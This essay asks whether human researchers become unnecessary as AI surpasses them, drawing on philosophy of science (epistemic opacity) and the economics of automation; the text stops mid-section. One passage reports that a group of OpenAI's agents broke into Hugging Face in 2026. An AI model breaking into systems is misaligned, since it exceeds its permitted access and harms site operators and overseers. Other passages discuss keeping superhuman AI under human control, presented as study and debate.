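# Whether people become unnecessary once AI does research better than they can

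## What it would mean for people to become unnecessary

The automation of science, the transfer of research work from people to machines, is older than artificial intelligence. In *More-than-human science*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Boesch recalls that mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did the computations for the first American space flights, and that computers did most of them for the Moon missions less than a decade later. AI systems now do work that looks less like arithmetic. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, and two of the people behind it shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other programs design physics experiments. Machines might one day do research so well that people have nothing left to add.

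Whether people would then be "unnecessary" depends on which of several things we mean by the word. The easiest way to separate these meanings is to follow one project from start to finish and ask, at each step, what would be lost if the person left.

### One project, step by step

A gravitational-wave detector picks up faint ripples in space that reach the Earth from events such as the merger of two neutron stars. Hundreds of researchers spent twenty to thirty years designing these instruments. Then Mario Krenn, who works on machine learning in science, and the physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari gave the problem to an AI system. The system found more than a dozen new designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. Krenn and Champion (2026) describe this work in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*.

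The project began when somebody chose a question because they wanted a better detector. Machines can choose questions too, and Boesch thinks that advanced AI may pursue some that human scientists have no motive to study. If people stopped choosing the questions, discoveries might well continue, but there would no longer be any assurance that someone wanted the answers.

The hypotheses come next, and in this case they are the designs themselves. Little is lost if a person stops proposing them, since on paper the program's designs beat the ones people had drawn up. The remaining worry, which Krenn and Champion point out, is that an artificial scientist may leave part of the search space unexplored because of a hidden bias in its architecture.

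Designing the test means deciding what counts as success, and this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a neural network that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer". It can score well by using non-medical information included in the images by mistake. A doctor might notice that the test rewards the wrong thing, but Ratti adds that scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate, so involving a doctor doesn't guarantee that the problem will be caught.

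Running the test is the step people can most easily hand over to machines. Nineteenth-century chemists had to see a particular change or smell a characteristic odour to tell what a sample contained. John Norton describes in *Experience generalized* how automated analysers, which don't rely on a chemist's senses, replaced almost all of these tests during the twentieth century.

The detector designs also need little human help with checking, because tools independent of the original algorithm can compute how well the designs perform. But removing a person from this step removes someone who can answer for the result. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees this as a serious problem. On our best account of how scientists depend on one another, she argues, they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for their research tools, and nobody can take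 full responsibility for a tool whose workings she cannot understand. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects that conclusion for much of AI-based science.

The team spent half a year trying to interpret the designs. They could compute that the designs worked, but could not find out why. The designs would have been just as sensitive without this analysis, but people would have lost a chance to learn some physics.

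Someone then has to decide whether to build the detector. Krenn and Champion expect people to remain "strategic leaders" in this decision, because the money could go elsewhere and the choice depends on what a society wants as well as on physics. Even if a machine made that choice better than any committee, the people who pay for the detector would have lost their say in it.

### Performance, operation and authority

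These are different kinds of loss, because a bad test makes the result worse, while a funding decision made without any human involvement may leave the result just as good or better.

People are unnecessary for *performance* when adding a person no longer makes the research better, faster or cheaper. They are unnecessary for *operation* when the research and the systems that do it would continue if people stopped taking part. They are unnecessary for *authority* when decisions about research take effect without any person's consent.

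Any of these can hold without the others. A chemist who sniffs the sample adds nothing to the chemical analyser's reading, so people are unnecessary for performance in that step. But if the laboratory were locked for a month, the machine would run out of samples and reagents. People still have to keep it running and decide what it analyses.

The faulty image classifier is the reverse case. Connected to a hospital's scanners, it could sort images for years without anyone operating it, repeating a mistake that a radiologist might have caught. People would be unnecessary for its operation but could still improve its performance, and the hospital's director could still switch it off.

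People keep authority over research as long as somebody can still say no to it, even if they contribute nothing else. For example, a city council could vote to close a self-running laboratory that no scientist could improve. People can also lose this authority while still contributing to the work. Suppose a founder leaves her fortune to research on terms that nobody can amend, and each year the money goes to whichever project a certain program ranks first. Scientists still run the experiments and make them better, but now that the founder is dead, the decision about what to study takes effect without anyone's consent. If she were alive and free to change the terms, her standing consent would count.

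In the performance sense, whether a person is unnecessary also depends on who that person is. A novice may slow a project down while an expert speeds it up, so people in general are unnecessary in this sense only when even the best-placed expert has nothing to add.

### Verifying, understanding and directing

A second distinction concerns what people do with a result. A *verified* finding is a claim that somebody has checked by methods the research community accepts. An *understood* finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. *Direction* is deciding which questions to pursue, what results mean for people, and when to stop.

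In everyday life, people often verify, understand or direct something without doing the other two. A cashier who checks a banknote under an ultraviolet lamp verifies that it is genuine, but she may not know why the ink glows, and she did not decide which notes the shop accepts. A retired pilot travelling as a passenger understands why the wing flaps extend before landing, but she has not checked that they did, and she has no say in where the plane lands. Her understanding relies on facts that engineers verified long ago, but she did not have to verify them herself. A patient who refuses an operation directs his own treatment, though he cannot read the scan or explain the disease.

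Krenn and Champion use a fairly sharp test for understanding, which they take from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By this test, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. An engineer who understands bridges can see that a longer span will sag more before she works out by how much. Researchers could do the calculations for the new detectors but lacked this kind of insight. Mathematicians would be in the same position if they had a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that none of them could explain.

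### Epistemic opacity

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys compared computers to scientific instruments because they extend the mathematics people can use, much as a telescope extends what people can observe. But in many simulations, he wrote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". He called such processes epistemically opaque, a term philosophers now use.

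*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines epistemic opacity and a stronger form of it, essential opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. She may overcome the weaker form by studying harder or asking a colleague, but essential opacity holds for any human being if "nature" covers the ordinary limits of human ability.

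Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* illustrates the difference with a case from revolutionary France, where Gaspard de Prony organised large numbers of human computers to produce mathematical tables for the new decimal system. Each worker needed to understand only her own step, so the whole could be opaque to her, but the mathematician in charge could, in principle, check every step. Nobody can do this for a modern climate simulation, which runs so many computations so fast that, as Humphreys stressed, no group of people could reproduce them in practice.

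The words "in practice" matter because Humphreys granted, in a passage quoted in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. He concluded that the need for speed was the root cause of the opacity he was discussing. That explanation fits simulations, but it fits neural networks less well. In a review of *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Thagard notes that the book gives a second source of opacity, the lack of any explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs, and slowing the computation down would not supply one. A person who followed every multiplication in a network might still not know what the numbers stand for. Ratti reports that Humphreys later wrote of "representational opacity" in such networks, because the computer, rather than its builders, constructs the internal representations.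 Alvarado (2021) goes further in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* and argues that some opacity does not arise from human limitations at all.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is a weakness in Humphreys's definition. A scientist may well know all the elements of a simulation if it is divided into a few large pieces, which would mean it is not opaque. She cannot know them all if the elements are single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. Beisbart summarises a revised definition from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, on which a process is opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. The standard comparison is the proof of the four-colour theorem, for which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to go through more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart prefers a broader definition,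 on which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to follow the steps in time for the decision-maker to use them.

The competing definitions of opacity matter because each fits a different human task. Opacity in Durán and Formanek's sense hinders verification, and in Beisbart's sense it also hinders understanding. Schliesser's definition concerns people who have to direct the work. The definitions can disagree about the same case, such as the detector designs. People can check by hand that a design works, so its justification is not opaque on the hand-checking definition, but it is on Beisbart's.

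### The hybrid and the automated scenario

In the same 2009 paper, Humphreys named two ways science might go on. In the *hybrid scenario*, people deal with science done at least partly by machines. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of it. He was concerned with how scientists would represent the world in each. Hybrid science needs models and outputs that suit the machine and also make sense to its human users, whereas automated science could ignore the users. He found the automated scenario more interesting but set it aside because he expected the near term to be hybrid.

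The hybrid scenario raises the problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, which he called the anthropocentric predicament. He thought the predicament had already arrived, since in many fields there were now "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". An authority in this sense is a source worth believing, as a cardiologist is on the heart, and need not have the power to make decisions. A machine could be the best available source on every question in physics without having the power to spend money.

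Humphreys defines the automated scenario by who carries out the science, which leaves open whether a person would still improve the work. In retelling the scenario, Boesch fills that gap by adding that computers would far surpass people and no longer need them. Neither version settles who could stop the research.

Boesch places present-day science in an advanced hybrid stage, in which people "still call the shots". But the hybrid scenario covers many levels of human involvement, from a physicist who rebuilds her simulation every week to an official who approves whatever appears on the screen. Ratti warns, borrowing from the debate about autonomous weapons, that a person can be in the loop without being able to influence or understand the system.

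### Three positions and five questions

Some people think human researchers will become unnecessary, because once machines do every step better, adding a person will only hold the work back. Others think people will stay useful because they will still contribute something that improves research. Still others think research needs people even if machines do it better, because people must be able to explain and contest the findings they live by, and to decide what research is for.

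The first two positions contradict each other about performance. The third could hold even if machines outperform people in every part of research, because it depends on understanding and authority. The three positions differ on five questions.

1. Does adding a person still improve the work? This is the performance question, and the answer may differ from one step of a project to the next.
2. Can people rely on results that no one understands? If verification is enough, one reason for keeping people in research loses much of its force.
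3. Can people learn concepts that a machine formed? The half-year spent on the detector designs ended in failure, but a better teacher or more time might have changed the outcome.
4. Can a weaker judge assess a stronger researcher? How much better the researcher is than the judge is the *capability gap*, and *scalable oversight* is the name for methods meant to let the judge cope with it.
5. Do people keep the power to direct what they no longer produce? Krenn and Champion expect that they will, even in a world where artificial scientists explore the universe without human input.

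## The argument that people drop out of research

People who expect human researchers to become unnecessary usually reason from what would happen to research as machines improve. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI systems come to do every research task at least as well as people do.
2. People hand over one task after another, because each handover saves time or money.
3. The tasks that people keep then take up most of the time a project needs.
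4. Laboratories compete, so those that remove the remaining human steps overtake those that don't.
5. Research on AI is itself one of the tasks, so each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

Anyone who accepts all five premises will expect people to disappear from research, first from the routine steps and eventually from the rest. Each premise has some merit, but together they support only a weaker conclusion.

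### Good's last invention

The oldest version of this argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, and he believed that humanity's survival depended on building one soon. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

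Good attached a condition, which Gizmodo and others leave out when they quote him. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought people would no longer be needed, at least for inventing things, but he wanted them to keep authority over the machine that replaced them. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Pablo Stafforini quotes on his website, he had said more bluntly that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, that people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome might be utopia or extermination. Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that control was possible, because such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

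Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his deduction doesn't depend on it. The deduction starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so it doesn't explain how people would leave research while machines are better at only some of it, which is the situation the other premises describe.

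### Better than any person, and better still with one

Many people who build AI systems now take the first premise seriously. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague realised they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rates it "fairly likely" that AI will match the best human researchers within years, but notes that even hard tests of AI research skill use self-contained tasks with quick feedback, unlike much real research.

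Pachocki co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with others including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper reports that AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Tentative extrapolations suggest they could complete projects that take months by mid-2028. But the paper also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

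The biggest doubt concerns what researchers call taste, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an account of how the company uses its AI model Claude to develop new models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggest that taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. They may be right, but taste is harder to train than coding, because nobody can score a choice of problem as quickly as a program that either runs or crashes.

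People could still add something even if the premise is true. If a program checks a hundred faulty detector designs and catches 95, and the best engineer catches 80, including four of the five that the program missed, the two together catch 99. Whether she helps depends on whether her mistakes differ from the program's, and we can't tell that from her lower score. She could also make the result worse, for example if she rejected sound designs and her colleagues believed her over the program.

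Proponents have two good replies. First, once the program catches 999 of every 1,000 faulty designs, the engineer can catch at most one more, but every project still has to wait for her. Second, another program, trained differently, might catch that last design more cheaply than she can. She would then have to improve on the best combination of programs, which is much harder than improving on one.

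In *The Legibility Problem* (Asimov Press, 2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter predicts that AI scientists will probably do better without people. His essay is mainly about *legibility*, the degree to which people can understand and use the knowledge that AI systems produce. The "legibility problem" is the risk that people become unable to understand this knowledge, even if engineers can see what happens inside the systems. Carter thinks people and machines are now starting to work as partners in science, but he doesn't expect this to last long. He points to chess, where human partners once made the programs stronger and later added nothing, and to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton.

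*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps at first but later holds the system back. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning, general methods that take advantage of ever cheaper computation. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same pattern occurred in Go about twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

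Sutton's argument doesn't support Carter's prediction as well as Carter thinks. Sutton writes about what researchers should build into AI systems, and people chose search and learning over the alternatives. A laboratory could follow his advice completely, building none of its knowledge of chemistry into the system, and still ask a chemist to look over the results. Sutton writes that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us", but somebody still has to choose the methods and decide what to search for. Carter grants that science is much more complicated than chess, where even the strongest program can't change how the pieces move.

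### Handing over one step at a time

Even if machines could do every task, people might not hand over all of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "automatability does not imply automation". Laboratories may keep employing people because new tools spread slowly or because regulations require it.

Handing over a task also creates new work. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel in the sense that the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to split the task into pieces, specify the novel decisions, check the output and correct the errors. In the model each of these costs grows in proportion to the length of the task:

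human effort = (novel share + checking + correcting + splitting) × number of decisions

A better AI makes the sum in brackets smaller. But as long as any of the four terms is above zero, a task twice as long needs twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, the effort per decision fell from 1.05 units to 0.06 when the AI could infer 99% of what the person wanted, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task's length.

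Liang admits that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, some of which might not hold. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, can take over much of the checking in mathematics. An AI that learned a person's wishes as it worked might need fewer and fewer instructions. Still, unlike checking and correcting, which people do because the AI makes mistakes, specifying is needed because somebody wants something from the project. Liang notes that an AI pursuing its own goals would need no instructions, but people would have little reason to want to save effort that way.

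### The bottleneck formula

The third premise is partly arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of the work that machines take over, measured by the time it used to take, and let *s* be how many times faster they do it. If the steps follow one another and the human steps take as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it can't be split among them.

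Suppose machines take over 90 days of work in a 100-day project and do it 100 times faster, so that part now takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days. That is about 9.2 times faster than before, and people's work takes up about 92% of the time.

| Share automated | Speed of the machines | Speed-up of the whole | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
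| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 99% |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 50% |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times | 0% |

Making the machines ten times faster barely helps this laboratory, because the tenth of the work that people still do limits the total speed-up to a factor of ten. Moving nine of the ten human days to the machines makes the project about 50 times faster than it was originally, and moving the last day as well doubles that. Automating the first tenth of the work makes the whole project only about 11% faster, while automating the last tenth makes it almost eleven times faster. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as fewer human steps remain.

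Anthropic already reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Good (1962) anticipated part of this problem, remarking that machines could communicate directly, whereas human committees depend on speech, which is slow.

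But the formula applies to any slow step, and much of the delay in research doesn't come from people. Suppose that eight of the ten remaining days are spent waiting for cells to grow, and people work for only two. If machines take over those two days of work, the speed-up rises from 9.2 to about 11, far short of 100. In drug research, where trials can take years, the gain may be even smaller.

Laboratories can also shorten human steps without removing them. If better tools let people finish their ten days' work in five, the original project runs about 17 times faster with everyone still involved. The formula measures only speed. A hospital that stops asking a radiologist to check its image classifier will get results sooner, but it will also miss mistakes the radiologist would have caught.

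### What competition removes

Combined with the fourth premise, this arithmetic predicts what laboratories will do. Chan and colleagues expect automated AI research to bring a major competitive advantage, and Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A laboratory that waits a week for a committee to meet will fall behind one that doesn't, unless the committee prevents serious mistakes.

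That proviso matters because competition removes steps that cost more than they bring in. If a human check prevents enough failed experiments or lawsuits, a laboratory that drops it may end up worse off. Rules that bind every competitor can also protect checks that are unprofitable. Drug companies compete with each other, for example, but none gains by skipping a trial that the regulator requires of all of them.

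Companies have also paused work while their rivals carried on. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd. Pachocki also says that the need for defences against dangerous AI is the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly.

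Proponents can reply that a pause at one company mostly moves the work elsewhere, and OpenAI's figures partly support this. When it restricted work on its Astra model that August, the computing power spent on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week across the training runs it analysed. Researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by switching to other models. The problem is worse between countries, since a national rule doesn't bind foreign laboratories and, as Anthropic points out, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Competition therefore seriously threatens human steps wherever no common rule protects them, but the threat depends on politics as much as on how good the machines are.

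### When AI research speeds itself up

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and because a shortage of human labour, data or computing power may slow the rest of the work. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for recent models is 9%, though it has been rising.

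In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether the process could take off with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computers. In this model, AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks and gets more research out of each unit of computing power. Both improvements have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return, which must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. These estimates are very uncertain, and progress took off in 49% of the simulations.

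In this model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so people never leave research. An explosion only requires that share to shrink quickly. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so the remaining human tasks were usually not the main obstacle.

The bottleneck formula treats every human step as irreplaceable, so with 90% of the work automated, research can speed up at most tenfold, however fast the machines become. Tadepalli's model assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. With the degree of substitution used in the paper and unlimited computing power, automating the same 90% would allow about 370 times as much research as people could do alone. Without substitution, the model's limit would also be ten. A laboratory might therefore gain an enormous amount while keeping its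 people, which weakens the case that it must get rid of them.

The premise that AI research speeds itself up mainly affects the timing. If this feedback turns out to be weak, machines might still take over every task, but more slowly, and institutions would have longer to decide which steps to keep for people.

### Losing the work without losing the veto

Even if all five premises were true, people could still be needed to exercise authority over research. Suppose machines do the entire hundred-day project in one day, and a person then spends an hour deciding whether anyone may use the result. With eight-hour days, the project is about 89 times faster than before, compared with 100 times without her review, so keeping her veto adds little delay.

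Her hour takes up a larger share of the project as machines get faster. At ten thousand times human speed, they would finish their work in about five minutes, and her hour would be more than nine-tenths of the total. An hour may also be too short for her to understand what she is approving. Chan and colleagues fear that people who take less part in AI research will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Other writers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions that no longer depend on their work. These are good reasons to think that people may find it hard to keep authority once they add nothing to the research. But they are claims about how institutions behave, and they don't follow from machines being better at research.

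Carter also leaves people a role at this point, despite his forecast about partnership. Discoveries have to become treatments, materials or policies before they are useful, and he argues that this can't happen if nobody can interpret them. He may overstate how much understanding this takes, since by his own account millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some seventy years, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. But a regulator could refuse to approve a drug that a machine had designed, even if the drug worked.

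## The argument that people stay useful

If people kept only a veto, they would control research but contribute nothing to it. Those who think people will keep contributing usually argue from economics that when a machine takes over a task, people move to other tasks, and that the steps machines can't do become more valuable as the other steps get cheaper.

### Moving to other tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking over old ones. A laboratory that buys an automatic analyser no longer needs a chemist to run each test by hand. But because tests are now cheaper, it may run more studies, which somebody has to plan. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of research on AI and innovation, explains that new tasks restore the demand for labour if people have a *comparative advantage* in them. Someone has a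 comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than the machine would.

American history fits this account. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, workers' share of income fell only from 65% to 58%. The automation estimates are rough because they come from querying ChatGPT, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Still, people clearly found other tasks to do as machines took over old ones.

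People may not always be able to move into new jobs when machines take over their old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before AI systems existed. A machine that had mastered each of these abilities could do the new job as soon as the job existed. Past automation left people with many abilities that machines lacked, so we can't infer from the record since 1950 what happens when few or none remain.

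### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow effects of automation to what they call weak links. In their model, production needs every task, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. An AI system could design a million gravitational-wave detectors, but there would be no measurements until somebody built one.

The logic resembles that of the bottleneck formula, but it applies to the value of work as well as its speed. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Then

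new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can replace another, and it lies between 0 and 1. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all the mental work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth. But nobody knows σ precisely, and with σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

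In the model, people do best if machines never learn to do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that calming a patient with dementia at night, or running a kindergarten class, will need people for decades at least. If such tasks make up 5% of the total and machines never learn them, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output by a factor of only about 3.6, again with σ at 0.3. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. Whatever machines produce becomes so abundant that it is almost free, and nearly all income goes to people.

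In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to research. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead identifies human verification as the scarce step and argues that the cost of verification will limit growth more than the cost of automation does.

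However, a weak link protects people only while machines can't do it, and the more expensive it becomes, the more there is to gain by automating it. If machines eventually do the last 5% too, Jones and Tonetti's model has the opposite result: growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of machines. When they fit the model to past trends in American business, the two futures look the same for about 75 years. Strong demand for human researchers today would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

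### Comparative advantage, worked through

People could have a comparative advantage even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a study needs data analyses and interviews, and each worker can do the following in an hour.

| | Analyses | or interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

In an hour, the person can do either one analysis or five interviews, so she gives up five interviews for each analysis. The AI gives up only one, because an analysis and an interview each take it 36 seconds. She should therefore do the interviews. Five interviews save the AI three minutes, enough for five more analyses, while one analysis would save it only 36 seconds.

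So an hour of her work saves three minutes of AI time. If computing costs $2 an hour, her hour is worth at most ten cents. Somebody also has to tell her whom to interview, and the AI has to read her notes. If coordinating with her takes more than three minutes of AI time, the laboratory does better without her even if she works for free. She can use comparative advantage to choose a job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job is worth paying for.

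Her pay would recover if computing were scarce. If other teams were willing to pay $2,000 for an hour of the AI's time, the three minutes she saves it would be worth $100. But scarcity would also raise the cost of coordinating with her. If coordination takes four minutes of the AI's time, she isn't worth hiring at any price of computing, because she uses more of its time than she saves.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the general case, assuming that AI can do every valuable kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. A person's wage then can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace her. People always earn something in this model because it has no coordination costs.

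Restrepo explains why machines wouldn't leave any essential work entirely to people, though comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of trade between countries, may seem to imply that they would. If the study needs 1,000 interviews a day and our interviewer can do about 40, the AI has to do most of the rest. An interview is then worth what it costs the AI to do one, whoever does it. Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually take part in all the work that growth depends on. They may leave people some other work, such as hospitality and live performance.

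It is uncertain how soon computing will become this cheap. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, note that many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. They cite an estimate that employing people for computer vision tasks will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. The interviewer's ten cents depends on an AI that already does a hundred interviews for $2.

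### What happens to wages

Korinek and Suh model how wages change as automation nears completion. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do ever more complex ones. Wages can rise forever if human work has no maximum complexity and enough hard tasks always remain. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Machines reach it in two of the simulations, after 20 years in one and five in the other, and in both, wages collapse before the last task is automated.

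Wages can also collapse while people still have plenty of work left to do, if automation moves faster than investment in machines and too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. In another of the simulations, wages later recover as investment catches up. Society could also choose to reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people whether or not they did the work better. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

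Restrepo is more hopeful about pay. He argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Our interviewer could turn down the ten cents and work in that zone. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land. Thompson and his co-authors add that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and it is much less clear that they would gain from completing it.

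Even on Restrepo's hopeful view, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. Scientific progress likewise comes to depend on the supply of computing instead of the number of researchers. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed". Human scientists might still improve performance a little by saving the machines some computing, but research would continue without them.

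None of this has to happen soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages, even though it would lower labour's share of income. Both results are for the economy as a whole, so a particular group of researchers could do much better or worse than average.

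### What people can do that machines can't

Other arguments for keeping people are based on particular abilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists several in which human scientists are still better than AI, including tacit experimental understanding, physical grounding, social intelligence and picking out important questions. Some of these advantages look much more likely to last than others.

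One argument that people will stay useful is that research needs *tacit skill*, the unwritten, hands-on knowledge that lets an experienced technician notice that a cell culture looks wrong. This argument rests mainly on a present limit of AI. King helped create Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments and ran them itself. Adam worked in a narrow field, but its successors are becoming more general. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) worry that AI connected to automated laboratories will let untrained people make dangerous pathogens without the tacit skill this used to require. If they are right, legitimate laboratories will also need much less of that skill.

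*Physical and field work* will probably stay slow for a long time. Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, expect testing to become the main constraint on science as ideas come to take almost no effort to produce. The cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and a new particle collider takes years to build. But a slow experiment doesn't necessarily need a person. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people can keep physical jobs while computing is limited because automating those jobs costs too much. If computing grows without limit, people keep them permanently only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. Nobody has shown that collecting soil samples or repairing a telescope is such a task, so this advantage also looks temporary, though it could last for decades.

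*Access to human subjects* is a lasting need, because a clinical trial is impossible without human volunteers. Old medical records can't replace them, because records show which treatments were associated with recovery but can't establish what caused it without further assumptions. Tomašev and his co-authors expect volunteers to become even scarcer as treatments become more personal, because fewer patients will suit each trial. However, volunteers contribute as research subjects, and AI could still replace the person running the trial.

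An interviewer's position depends on what the people she interviews want. If refugees will describe their journey only to another person, no amount of AI time can replace her five interviews, and the ten-cent limit no longer applies. Thompson and his co-authors make a similar point about athletes, whose work is valuable because a human does it. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last once machines were good enough. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI could match the best ones. Some people surely would, but they might be too few to keep many researchers employed.

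*Judgment about what matters* combines research taste with knowledge of what people want from research. People's advantage in taste depends on a present limit of AI. Tomašev and his co-authors think that current systems are better at combining known ideas than at making conceptual leaps, but they expect the systems to improve. People's advantage in knowing what they want has a lasting basis, because the wishes are their own and may change. Still, a machine might learn to predict those wishes so well that asking people no longer improved the choice of project.

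### Training the supervisors

Tomašev and his co-authors expect human scientists to move gradually from doing research to directing and overseeing the AI systems that do it. A scientist would become something like the head of a large laboratory, who is responsible for work she mostly doesn't do herself.

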